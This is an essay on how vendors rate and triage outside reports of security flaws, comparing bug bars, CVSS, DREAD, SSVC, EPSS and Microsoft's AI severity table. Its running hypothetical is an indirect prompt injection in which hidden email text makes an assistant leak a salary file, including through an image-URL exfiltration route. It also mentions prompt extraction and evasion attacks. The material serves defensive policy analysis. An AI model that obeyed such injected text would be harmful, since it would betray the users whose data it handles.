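# Severity-based bug bars for AI security reports from outside researchers

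## What is decided when an outsider reports a flaw in an AI system?

A bug bar is a table that gives each kind of security flaw a severity level, usually from Low to Critical, with a rule on which levels the organisation must fix. Software companies use bug bars to sort the flaws that their own engineers find and those that outside academics, hobbyists and professional bug hunters report. Companies have put machine-learning models into search engines, office software and customer service. Outsiders now report flaws in those products too, and some companies have extended their bug bars to cover them.

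The table is based on the idea that harm determines how a company handles a report. It is hard for outsiders to tell how far this holds for AI systems, and how much depends on whether the company regards the behaviour as a flaw, what a repair would cost, and whether a repair exists. A company that receives a report decides whether it describes a vulnerability, how severe the vulnerability is, whether and when to fix it, and whether to pay the person who found it. Researchers can easily mistake one of these decisions for another. For example, a researcher who isn't paid may conclude that the company denies the flaw when its engineers are already repairing it.

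### An email with hidden text

In a hypothetical case, a vendor sells an office assistant built on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. An employee called Maria asks it every morning to summarise her inbox. The assistant can also open files that colleagues have shared with her and send email in her name. One day a stranger sends Maria what looks like a routine enquiry. The message also contains instructions, written in white text on a white background so that Maria doesn't see them, to find a colleague's salary spreadsheet and email it to the stranger. The assistant reads the instructions along with the rest of the message and follows them.

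A security researcher discovers this using her own test accounts, so that nobody's real data leaks. To tell the vendor, she needs somewhere to send a report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found no public reporting channel at 36% of them, not even a security email address. Another 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 40% ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws.

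In the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024), Andrew Paverd, a research manager at Microsoft, describes what should happen when the company receives a report. A clock starts when the report arrives. Staff at the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which receives and rates such reports, try to reproduce the problem and ask the researcher about anything unclear. They then work out the severity with the product's engineers, who start on a fix at the same time. If the report qualifies for a bounty, the company begins the payment process. Once a fix is in place, it encourages the researcher to publish. Paverd was describing the intended process, so his account doesn't show how an average report is handled.

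Security teams call the early part of this process triage, the first assessment of whether a report is valid, how severe it is and what happens next. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher keeps the flaw private while the vendor works on it, and the two then agree on when to go public. One reason Paverd gave for setting a definite timeline is that researchers deserve one in return for holding back their findings. OpenAI, as a vendor, also commits to keeping reports confidential until it has a solution or a sufficient mitigation.

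A flaw may also concern more than one company. The office assistant, for example, could well run on a model its vendor rents from another company. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes one way to handle such cases. Experts at the university's CERT Coordination Center review a report and, if it warrants the effort, arrange disclosure with all the affected developers.

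### Is it a vulnerability?

Before rating a report, the vendor applies a scope test to check whether the programme accepts reports of this kind about this product. The test relies on a definition of a vulnerability. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* uses wording from MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the main public catalogue of software flaws. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the computational logic of software or hardware that, when exploited, harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means that the wrong person reads or changes something, or the system stops working. Maria's case passes the test easily because a stranger now has the salary file.

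In a weaker case, the hidden text only makes the assistant write Maria's summary in rhyme. A stranger has still altered what Maria reads, so a determined reporter could claim a loss of integrity. On the podcast, Paverd said he would look at the effect. Researchers must report anything that harms other users, he said, and Microsoft will address it immediately, but if the AI only behaves a little differently, the company first asks whether the report meets the bar. That is sensible, but it means Microsoft is already judging harm when it decides whether there is a vulnerability to rate.

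Other definitions are much broader. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a flaw as any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A false or abusive answer can therefore count as a flaw even if nobody's data has leaked. They concede that this definition depends on normative choices about acceptable AI behaviour, which others may dispute. They also surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that the scope was often ambiguous even after a careful reading of the documentation, so a reporter may not know before submitting whether anyone will rate her report for severity.

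### How severe is it?

Severity is how much harm the flaw could do if someone exploited it. Microsoft's *Prioritize security issues*, a guide for engineers, rates breaches that disclose sensitive information as Critical. Important covers problems such as a system that becomes unusable with no known workaround, and Moderate covers problems that may have a workaround. The remaining ratings are Low and a label for threats that the team has examined and found irrelevant. The leaked salary file is Critical on this rough scale, though a more detailed table could rate it differently.

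A bug bar lets people look up these severity levels. In *(Managing) risky business*, Lipner (2018), writing as head of the software industry group SAFECode, describes it as a severity rating for each likely scenario that could follow from leaving a flaw unfixed. His example of a critical flaw lets an attacker gain extra privileges on a network-facing server, while his example of a low-severity flaw forces someone to restart one program on one computer. In Microsoft's general bug bar, a Critical flaw in server software may drop to Important if the attack requires the victim to do something. In the case of Maria's assistant, it is unclear whether asking for a summary counts.

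To use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an assessor enters the characteristics of a flaw into a formula and gets a score from 0.0 to 10.0. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the bands: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0. FIRST, a US non-profit, owns and manages the system, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.

Severity is narrower than risk. Lipner defines risk as a product:

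risk = threat × vulnerability × consequences

Threat is how hard and how skilfully an adversary will try, vulnerability is how likely it is that a way in exists, and consequences are the harm that follows. He adds that nobody has good ways of measuring any of the three. A severity rating is closest to a measure of consequences, and it mostly leaves out whether any stranger is likely to write to Maria.

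### Does the vendor fix it, and does the reporter get paid?

The fix threshold is the lowest severity level at which the organisation commits to fixing a flaw. If this vendor sets it at Important, it will fix the file leak but not the rhyming summary.

Real criteria usually include more than a severity threshold. Under its servicing criteria for Windows, Microsoft asks whether a reported flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough. A security boundary separates parts of a system with different levels of trust, such as one user's files and another's. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance "where commercially reasonable". If either is no, the default is to consider the flaw for the next version of Windows. The commercial condition lets Microsoft consider cost after rating the severity. Lipner gives the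 final say to the product manager, who has the authority to accept the risk of shipping with a known flaw once a security manager of equal rank has made sure that the product manager understands that risk.

Vendors decide whether to pay for a report separately from whether to fix the flaw. The Windows criteria have one column for the intention to fix and another for the bounty. By default, Microsoft does not issue updates for ways around its "defence-in-depth" features, which make attacks harder but cannot stop them outright. Yet active bounty programmes cover many of these features, so a researcher can be paid for a finding that Microsoft has not promised to fix. Vendors also fix some flaws without paying for the report. The vendor in the invented case might fix Maria's assistant within a week and pay nothing, because the product is still a preview version that its bounty does not list.

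Here is how an imaginary vendor with a fix threshold at Important might answer five reports about the same assistant.

| Report | Vulnerability? | Severity | Fix? | Payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text sends a colleague's file to a stranger | Yes | Critical | Yes | Yes |
| The same flaw in a preview version outside the bounty | Yes | Critical | Yes | No |
| A way around the hidden-text filter that leaks nothing by itself | Yes | Low | Next version, perhaps | Yes, if the bounty covers the filter |
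| Hidden text makes the summary rhyme | Disputed | Low at most | No | No |
| The user talks the assistant into writing abuse | No, on a security-only definition | No rating | Perhaps, by a safety team | No |

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies a flaw in a catalogue maintained by MITRE, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Reporters sometimes treat the number as a further verdict, but it doesn't measure severity. Under the CVE Program's guidance, any publicly disclosed vulnerability that meets the criteria should get one, whatever its severity. OpenAI generally assigns numbers for software it distributes but doesn't generally reserve them for problems on its own servers. Under such a policy, a vendor could fix a Critical flaw in a hosted assistant and pay for the report without the flaw getting a CVE number.

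The criteria for AI have been in dispute. In 2024 Paverd said the industry was still learning what should qualify. Undated CVE Board minutes record a working group's draft playbook on issues such as prompt injection. The group held that most problems arise in the applications and few in the models themselves. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that failures such as adversarial prompts and poisoned training data do not fit the definition of a vulnerability. NVIDIA releases models, so it has an interest in whether such failures count as vulnerabilities.

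### Why AI flaws strain rules written for ordinary software

The attack on Maria is a prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect because the text arrives in something the model reads for somebody else, here an email. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the model. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives an early example: a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. The term content-related issue covers reports that a model produces harmful or false content without any breach of data or permissions.

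All of these fit badly into procedures built for ordinary code. The first difficulty is reproducing the report, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on each run. If the hidden text works in 15% of attempts, an MSRC-style analyst who tries it five times has a 44% chance of never seeing it work (0.85 to the fifth power), and may close the report as invalid. With twenty attempts the chance falls to about 4%. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, therefore recommend that reports state how often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts. The analyst also has to test the right system. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the location, but most reporting forms have a fixed field only for the model's name. A low success rate should not reassure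 the vendor much, because an attacker can send a thousand emails.

Repair is even harder. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a classic website flaw in which an attacker types something into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can fix the cause with parameterised queries, which hold the visitor's input in a slot that the database never executes. A language model has no such slot, because it receives the vendor's instructions and the stranger's email as one run of text and predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word. Developers can mark the email as data or train the model to prioritise instructions, and both help, but David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixed.

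He would rather limit the damage with ordinary code around the model. One rule he likes reduces a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Maria's assistant would then be unable to open shared files or send mail while it was reading a stranger's message. That would stop the leak but make the assistant less useful. The vendor could instead filter out white text and close the report. The demonstration would no longer work, but the next attacker would use another trick. Whether the flaw counted as "fixed" would depend on whether that means blocking the demonstration or removing the weakness.

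Companies must also decide what the system should have done. A payroll program that prints the wrong total fails a written standard, but no comparable document specifies which jokes an assistant may tell or how firmly it must refuse a dubious request. This makes jailbreaks and content-related issues especially hard to judge. Companies cite all these difficulties in their published policies as grounds for refusing reports. Among the 48 companies that mentioned AI flaws, Piao and colleagues found seven that excluded some reports as expected model behaviour, five that cited a lack of reproducibility and two that said a patch was not possible. Eight cited too little demonstrable impact, the only one of these reasons that resembles a severity judgment. The counts are small, and because they come from policy texts, they show what companies announce, which may differ from how they treat a particular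 report.

Researchers disagree about whether AI flaws call for separate rules. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) that machine-learning models need their own disclosure process. Piao and colleagues set out the opposing view, that reports should be judged by the outcome rather than the mechanism. On this view, if customer data leaks, the vendor should pay for the report and repair the flaw, whichever kind of injection caused it. Their tally gives that view some support. All nine policy entries that named improper data access accepted it, while eight of the eleven on jailbreaks and six of the seven on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) ruled them out. Prompt injection fell in between, with ten acceptances and four exclusions. The researcher with the white-text email would probably have a better chance of acceptance if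 her report began with the stolen spreadsheet.

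## Why should severity alone decide what gets fixed?

Software teams also set bug bars for bugs that have nothing to do with security, which are most of the bugs they handle. Ben, a program manager at Microsoft, described the practice in a December 2004 blog post. The bar was a list of conditions that a bug had to meet before the team would fix it in the coming release. For a service pack, the list might include crashes, lost data and problems that customers had reported. Microsoft's teams met regularly to review new bugs, and Ben wrote that when people disagreed about one, asking whether it met the bar settled the argument.

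A commenter described an application that didn't save its column widths between sessions. The commenter's colleagues had postponed the fix because the bug was too minor, and nobody could say when it would qualify for one. Ben suggested waiting for a customer to complain, which would get the bug over the bar. He also explained that teams at Microsoft usually keep the bar low early in development and raise it as the shipping date approaches, so they fix fewer and fewer bugs. This makes sense for a bug like the column widths, because any change may break something else, and a team about to ship has little time to find out.

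Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* recommends that a team decide early which severity levels of security flaw it must fix and how quickly, for example all Critical and Important flaws within a set period. The team should never relax that rule afterwards. It may update its severity table as new kinds of attack appear, but it may not let more flaws through because the release is close.

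Sullivan (2010), in *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010*, explained the reasoning to outside developers. He listed four things that programmers, testers and managers weigh when they sort bugs:

- how much code they would have to test again after the fix
- how close the project is to release
- how many users the change would affect
- whether the bug is holding up other tests or repairs

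Sullivan accepts all four for ordinary bugs but says none should play any part in deciding whether to fix a security bug, because they make no difference to an attacker. If a team finds a vulnerability a week before its deadline, the attacker will exploit it just the same.

The argument is stronger for rating a flaw than for deciding whether to fix it. All four factors describe the vendor's position, and none changes what an attacker could do, so none belongs in a measure of harm. To exclude them from the decision to fix as well, Sullivan must also assume that leaving the flaw in place harms customers more than a late product or a rushed repair would. An untested patch could, for example, stop a customer's payroll system from working. The assumption is probably true of most serious flaws and false of many trivial ones, which is a good reason to apply the rule only above a fix threshold.

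### DREAD, the method that came before

Microsoft's engineers had earlier scored security bugs with a method called DREAD, named after its five parameters: damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Whoever filed the bug gave each parameter a number from 1 to 10, and the average was the rating. Sullivan uses an invented case to show what could go wrong. Doug, a developer, finds a blind SQL injection in the administration page of his team's web application. "Blind" means the attacker must infer the injected command's results from how the page behaves. Tina, a tester, scores the same bug.

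| Parameter | Doug | Tina | Their reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage potential | 5 | 10 | Both write that an attacker could read and alter the product database |
| Reproducibility | 10 | 10 | Both can reproduce it every time |
| Exploitability | 2 | 10 | Doug thinks it takes an expert and a lot of time; Tina knows of automated tools |
| Affected users | 1 | 10 | Doug counts few users; Tina notes that those few are administrators |
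| Discoverability | 1 | 10 | Doug says that no user page links to it; Tina says that the name "admin.aspx" is easy to guess |
| Average | 3.8 | 10.0 | |

The team would certainly have fixed the bug before release if Tina had found it first, but the product might well have shipped with it if Doug had. Some of the difference in their ratings comes from Doug's not knowing about attack tools, which training could fix. The first row is more worrying because Doug and Tina agree completely about the damage and still choose different numbers for it. Microsoft's security team concluded that it couldn't rely on such a system and replaced it with the security bug bar.

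With a bug bar, Doug and Tina would look the flaw up instead of scoring it. An attacker who alters the database is tampering with data on a server. Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, an illustrative version of the table from the company's Security Development Lifecycle, rates lasting changes to a database as Important if they happen in a "default/common" scenario, and gives SQL injection by a logged-in user as an example. The rating drops to Moderate if the attack depends on an unusual set-up, and rises to Critical if someone who hasn't logged in can use the injection to run code.

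Microsoft counts a feature as default/common if it is active out of the box or reaches more than 10% of users, so if the administration page comes switched on, Doug can't object that hardly anyone uses it. The likely rating is Important. Doug and Tina could then disagree only about whether the page is on by default, whether the attacker needs to log in and whether the injection can run code. They can test all of that on a copy of the application, whereas no test could show whether the damage was a 5 or a 10.

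Sullivan calls the result objective, which is too strong. CVSS also has assessors enter fixed characteristics of a flaw, but when *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 59 people a second time, 68% rated the same flaws differently than they had before.

### How an engineer looks up a severity

The engineer starts with the type of effect, using another Microsoft mnemonic, STRIDE. It stands for spoofing (posing as somebody else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny having done something), information disclosure, denial of service (making a system unusable) and elevation of privilege (gaining rights that the attacker shouldn't have). The next choice is between client and server, since an attack that stops one person's program does less harm than one that stops a server for everyone. The remaining details depend on the effect. For denial of service on a server,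 the sample table covers every combination:

| Attacker | Where it works | Permanent | Temporary, amplified | Temporary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Default/common | Important | Important | Moderate |
| Anonymous | Special set-up | Important | Important | Low |
| Logged in | Default/common | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Logged in | Special set-up | Moderate | Low | Low |

"Permanent" means that an administrator has to restart or reinstall something. An amplified attack does damage disproportionate to the attacker's effort. Microsoft's example is a 10-byte packet that triggers a 2,048-kilobyte response. None of these attacks is Critical, a level used in the sample mostly for attacks that let a stranger run code on the machine or write to its files.

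A flaw that only a logged-in attacker can use gets a lower rating than one an anonymous attacker can use, even when the server goes down for just as long. Microsoft notes in its definitions that logging in implies some record by which the company can identify the attacker. For one kind of attack on client software, the lack of an "audit and punish trail" is among the conditions for an Important rating. These are reasons to think an attack less likely, but they don't change how much harm it would do. So the table measures harm and, to a small extent, who can attack and how easily. The ratings still depend on the flaw and the system around it, not on the vendor's budget.

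User interaction matters mainly for client software. A flaw that lets a remote attacker run code on a victim's computer is Critical, but it drops to Important if the victim has to do something "extensive" first. Typing in a web address or clicking through a yes/no question counts as extensive, but previewing an email or following a link in one doesn't. Microsoft wants to separate attacks that spread quickly from those slowed by needing someone to act. Engineers don't have to guess how many people would click through a warning, because the presence of a warning is enough to lower the rating. User interaction can't lower elevation of privilege below Important.

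Under these definitions, Maria's morning request for an inbox summary looks much more like previewing mail than typing in an address. An engineer who treated it like previewing mail would have no grounds for lowering the hidden-text attack's rating. This is only an analogy, however, because Microsoft wrote the definitions before office assistants existed.

Sullivan also showed developers how to build the table into Team Foundation Server, Microsoft's system for tracking development work. The engineer picks the effect and its scope from menus, and the software fills in the severity in a field that nobody can edit. A team with a specific business reason may then set the bug's overall severity higher than the table does, but never lower. A determined manager can still argue for a different menu entry, but he would have to misdescribe the flaw, and his colleagues could check.

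### Flaws that combine with intended behaviour

An attacker can often get further with a small flaw by using features that work as the vendor intended. Under its severity table for Windows, Microsoft rates a flaw at a worse class of vulnerability if an attacker can reach that class by combining the flaw with "by-design" behaviour. The May 2021 edition of the table already included this rule.

Suppose a flaw lets a stranger read one file at a known location on a server. On its own, this is Moderate information disclosure. But the file contains an administrator's password, so the stranger can log in as the administrator. Under the combination rule, the flaw counts as elevation of privilege by a remote, anonymous user, which is Critical. A manager can't lower the rating by arguing that the file leak is minor and that the login page has no bug.

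Microsoft gives spoofing a lower rating, Low, when the fake window is only one step in a larger attack that relies on a different browser bug. This is probably because Microsoft can stop that attack by fixing the other bug, whereas it has no plans to change a login page that works. Anyone who finds a way to reach by-design behaviour can therefore keep using it until somebody fixes the flaw that led there.

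The same reasoning would matter a lot for AI assistants, because most of what makes them dangerous, such as being able to send email, is intended. If Maria's vendor looked only at the hidden text, it would see a model that follows the wrong instructions, but under the combination rule it would have to rate the loss of the salary spreadsheet.

### What Windows adds to severity

A flaw in Windows can be severe and still fail Microsoft's test for a security update, because the company first asks whether the flaw violates a security boundary or a security feature. The Register's *Microsoft reveals which Windows bugs it might decide not to fix* (2018) reported that the question in the June 2018 draft of this test was whether the flaw broke a promise Microsoft had committed to defending. In the published version, the question is whether the flaw violates the "goal or intent" of the boundary or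 feature. Microsoft released that version in September 2018 with the severity table, saying it wanted researchers to know what to expect.

Microsoft now lists ten boundaries for Windows, including those between users, between a website and the rest of the computer, and between virtual machines on the same hardware. Anything Microsoft hasn't listed is by default not a boundary. The best-known exclusion is the separation between administrators and the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program with administrator rights that takes over the ordinary Windows kernel has complete control of the machine, but Microsoft doesn't treat this as a breach because an administrator can already turn off security features and remove updates.

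So the first question adds a scope test, based on what the product was meant to prevent. Any vendor needs a similar test, because without one a researcher could report as a vulnerability that a computer's owner can delete her own files.

It also gives the vendor considerable control, since the vendor writes the list. Microsoft promises no updates for its defence-in-depth features, such as the prompt that asks for consent before a program changes system settings, so the feasibility of a repair influences the outcome before anyone has rated the harm. This approach would suit AI vendors well, because if David C is right about prompt injection, they could describe every filter against it as defence in depth and promise updates for none of them.

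Microsoft has changed the list over time. It added the exclusion for administrators in January 2019, and in October 2024 it added boundaries around parts of Windows that hardware virtualisation protects. It also reserves the right to decide whether to address a report "based on the assessed risk". That clause would let Microsoft overrule the answers to both of its questions, and it refers to risk rather than severity.

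### Severity is neither risk nor urgency

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, home of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), have criticised severity scores for years. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reported their complaint that too many organisations use CVSS base scores to judge how much risk a flaw poses to them. The base score describes the flaw itself, not whether anyone is attacking it or whether the affected system runs a hospital or a school newsletter.

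*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019) proposed an alternative called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw and follows a decision tree to an action, without a numerical score. Companies that write patches use a different tree from companies that install them. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, developed its own tree in 2020 for public bodies and critical infrastructure, according to its *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*.

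*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021, version 2) treats technical severity as one consideration among several. It also criticizes the precision of CVSS scores. The designers of CVSS meant scores to be accurate to within half a point, so by the paper's estimate a flaw that scores 8.9 has a 40% chance of being Critical rather than High. The paper puts the error in practice at 1.5 to 2.5 points, enough to make most of the decimal places meaningless. It describes its own decision trees as hypotheses that need testing before anyone can call them fit for use.

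A company that writes patches considers four things under SSVC. The first is whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw or a working demonstration is public. It then considers how useful the flaw is to an attacker, which depends on whether an attack can run automatically and how much each target is worth. The other two are the degree of control that the attacker gains and the danger to public safety. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation* sets out all 36 combinations of answers, each with one of four priorities. These five give a fair idea of the table:

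| Exploitation | Usefulness to attacker | Control gained | Danger to the public | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None known | Laborious | Partial | Minimal | Defer |
| Public demonstration | Laborious | Partial | Minimal | Scheduled |
| Active attacks | Laborious | Partial | Minimal | Out-of-cycle |
| None known | Super effective | Total | Significant | Out-of-cycle |
| Active attacks | Super effective | Partial | Minimal | Immediate |

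The first three rows could all describe the same flaw in different months. Each attack does no more harm in the third row than in the first, but the vendor has gone from leaving the flaw alone to pulling engineers off other projects to fix it. The last two rows reverse the order that a bug bar would give. A flaw that gives attackers partial control and is already being exploited gets priority over one that gives total control and endangers the public but has no known exploitation. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* calls the exploitation value "mutable" because new evidence may turn up on any day, but a bug bar has no rule for changing a rating in response to such evidence.

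Sullivan's four factors are missing from SSVC too. Spring and colleagues mention that some patches require rewriting a large part of a program, but they leave that cost out of the supplier's questions. They do recognise "change risk", the cost of testing an update and of fixing anything it breaks, and they allow an organisation worried about this risk to lower the priorities throughout its tree. CERT/CC adds that two teams may legitimately assign different priorities to the same combination of answers if each records its choice and applies it consistently. An organisation can therefore consider cost when it writes its rule, but not when it applies the rule to a particular bug. This is close to what Microsoft means by never relaxing the bar. SSVC is an argument against using severity alone, but it doesn't justify lowering a bug's priority to meet a release date.

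### Can exploitation data do better?

An organisation can try to predict attacks as well as check whether they have begun. FIRST, the body that runs CVSS, also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates daily the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, used the catalogue to compare EPSS with CVSS. They imagined an organisation that could examine only 5% of newly published flaws, or 1,919 out of 38,368 for most of 2025. They ranked the flaws by their scores 30 days after publication, then checked which ones CISA added to its catalogue over the following 180 days. Of the 40 flaws added, the top 5% by EPSS included 16 and the top 5% by CVSS included 5. For the first quarter of 2026, EPSS caught 3 of 11 and CVSS caught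 4, but those numbers are too small to mean much. Both methods missed more than half of the exploited flaws in both periods.

A more basic problem with the CVSS list was that the scores marked many flaws as severe but couldn't rank them against each other. So many flaws scored 9.8 that they took 1,678 of the list's 1,919 places, and Martinuz and Ceravolo had to choose among them by publication date. With the best possible luck in that choice, the CVSS result for 2025 would have risen from 5 to 9.

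EPSS looks weaker in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues applied CVSS, SSVC, EPSS and a machine-learned exploitability index to 600 flaws from four months of Microsoft's monthly security updates and found very little agreement among the four. Fewer than 20% of the flaws that entered CISA's catalogue had ever had an EPSS probability above 50% beforehand. CVSS, however, tended to give higher scores to flaws that attackers later exploited.

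The two studies are compatible, because a flaw can have one of the highest EPSS scores and still have a low probability of being exploited. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe one that reached the top 5% a week after publication with a probability of 3.5%, and CISA added it to the catalogue less than three months later. EPSS can therefore help a vendor decide what to fix first, but it would be a terrible way to decide what to fix at all. A vendor that repaired only flaws with a probability above 50% would have left more than four-fifths of the exploited flaws in Koscinski and colleagues' sample unrepaired until the attacks were known.

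SSVC has a weakness too. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) found that SSVC separated the flaws in the paper's dataset much less finely than the numerical scores did. Spring and colleagues would not be troubled by this, because they think flaws with the same priority can be patched in any convenient order and the finer ranking that CVSS offers is mostly noise.

### A fix threshold and an order of work

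Defenders of the bug bar can reply that these criticisms are about the order in which a vendor fixes flaws, while the bar determines which flaws it must fix. When setting the order, the vendor is free to consider attacks, predictions and anything else that seems useful. Microsoft has long kept the two decisions separate in its publications. According to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), it introduced a separate Exploitability Index for its products in 2008.

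CERT/CC's table strongly supports this reply. Only one of its 36 combinations leads to "defer". In the other 35, the vendor fixes the flaw, and the evidence about attacks affects only how soon. Much of the data on exploitation also arrives too late for the first decision. EPSS covers known, published vulnerabilities, so a flaw just reported in confidence by a researcher has no score when the vendor must decide whether to fix it. Flaws in hosted AI services may never get a score, because some vendors don't give them CVE numbers.

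The separation is imperfect even in that table. The one deferred combination becomes "scheduled" as soon as somebody publishes a working demonstration, so for minor flaws the evidence about attacks decides whether the vendor acts at all. A vendor with a fixed severity threshold would ignore the demonstration and might leave a Low flaw unfixed while thousands of people exploited it, which is hard to defend.

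A shortage of engineers causes more trouble. A vendor might receive twelve reports a month above its threshold and have the staff to repair ten. After a year, 24 flaws are waiting. If the vendor always repairs the most severe first, the least severe may never be fixed. The vendor has promised to fix every flaw above the threshold, but the order of work decides which ones it fixes. Spring and colleagues think the industry normally lacks the resources to patch every known vulnerability.

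Deadlines help because a team that forgets a flaw then breaks a rule. Microsoft combines them with a procedure for exceptions. A team that can't meet a deadline has to explain why, describe how it will reduce the risk in the meantime, and give a repair plan and an expiry date for the exception. The more severe the risk, the more senior the manager who must approve it. Microsoft acknowledges that organisations sometimes have to accept risks because of business priorities and limited resources. Lipner likewise expects managers to discuss flaws that are found late or whose repair needs lengthy testing, which are the circumstances Sullivan wanted to exclude. Cost and schedule therefore do affect the final decision, but a named manager has to take responsibility for it, and the severity rating doesn't change. This seems to me the most defensible version of the rule, though it is weaker than Sullivan's.

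Microsoft defines its AI Bug Bar as criteria for both classifying and prioritising vulnerabilities in AI systems, so a single severity rating may determine both whether engineers fix a flaw and how long it waits.

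## How does Microsoft's bug bar for AI systems assign a severity?

Microsoft publishes its AI bug bar as the *Microsoft Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, a table in three parts. Inference manipulation covers attacks that change a model's answer to a particular request without changing the model itself. Model manipulation covers tampering with a model during training. Inferential information disclosure covers attacks that use a model's answers to infer secrets about the model, its training data or other people's inputs.

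The table covers only flaws that arise from the use of AI. If somebody downloads a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour) from a badly configured storage account, MSRC treats that as ordinary information disclosure and rates it under its older tables. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, the post that announced the AI table, adds that changing stored weights counts as tampering and making a model respond slowly counts as denial of service.

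The table does not set a severity at which Microsoft will fix a flaw. For online services, Microsoft promises to always prioritise Important and Critical flaws. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of how large companies respond to AI risks, quotes a Microsoft statement that outside reports that "meet our triage bar" go to the product's developers to mitigate. It is unclear what Microsoft does about a Moderate flaw in an AI system.

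### Does the victim have to click?

Prompt injection and input perturbation, which means altering a valid input so that the model gets it wrong, have the same three ratings:

| What the attacker can do | User interaction | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | None (zero-click) | Critical |
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | Some, such as one or more clicks | Important |
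| Influence or manipulate the output | Not considered | Content-related issue |

Suppose Microsoft ran Maria's assistant and received two reports about it. In one, an email's hidden text makes the assistant find the salary spreadsheet and place an image in its summary. The image's web address points to the attacker's server and has the salaries encoded at the end. Maria's browser requests the image to display it, which sends the salaries to the attacker. In the other report, the assistant writes the same address as a link, so the attacker gets the salaries only if Maria clicks it. The bug bar would rate the image flaw Critical and the link flaw Important.

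Microsoft (2025) describes both techniques in an article on its defences against indirect prompt injection. It says the image works "without any user interaction", although in its typical scenario the user has first asked the model to summarise a web page. Maria's request for a summary therefore shouldn't count as interaction, which the older bug bar left unclear.

Once the salaries have leaked, the harm is the same whether they leaked through the link or the image. The click matters because it reduces the number of victims. If an attacker writes to 1,000 employees and 5% of them click, the link exposes 50 people's files, while the image exposes all 1,000. But Microsoft doesn't consider how many people would click, and a link labelled "Open your summary" could get far more than 5% to do so. Microsoft's older bug bar is stricter, because a flaw that runs code on the victim's computer stays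 Critical even if the victim has to follow a link in an email, whereas needing one click is enough to bring a flaw in an AI system down from Critical.

Microsoft can also lower a flaw's rating by adding a defence. Where it can't sufficiently detect or block an attack, it asks the user to approve the action. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. If an injected instruction produced a malicious draft and the user sent it, the flaw would presumably be rated Important. That rating is fair if users read their drafts carefully, but somewhat low if they approve too many a day to check each one.

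Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user didn't intend. It points out that any text put into a model's input is meant to influence the output, so influence alone can't be a flaw. Hidden text that only makes a summary rhyme, for example, gets no severity.

This works well for rhymes. But suppose the hidden text makes the assistant tell Maria that a supplier has changed its bank account, and she pays the next invoice to the attacker. The assistant has leaked nothing and taken no action itself, so on a literal reading this is a content-related issue, even though Maria's employer has lost money. MSRC might treat it as spoofing, which its older tables cover, but a researcher couldn't predict that from the AI table.

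The ratings fit input perturbation even less well. When Microsoft announced the table, it said the researcher must show a clear alteration to the input that consistently produces wrong outputs and has a demonstrable security impact. If an attacker wears patterned glasses that make a face-recognition lock mistake him for an employee, he is arguably performing a privileged action on the employee's behalf, which is rated Critical.

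Suppose an attacker alters a malicious file until a virus scanner lets it through. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in an earlier Microsoft guide to attacks on machine learning, gave this kind of evasion as an example of perturbation. The attacker hasn't yet taken anyone's data or acted in anyone's name, so a literal reading of the bug bar makes this a content-related issue. That category fits a virus scanner's failure poorly, and Microsoft seems to have written these ratings with chat assistants in mind.

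### Poisoned models

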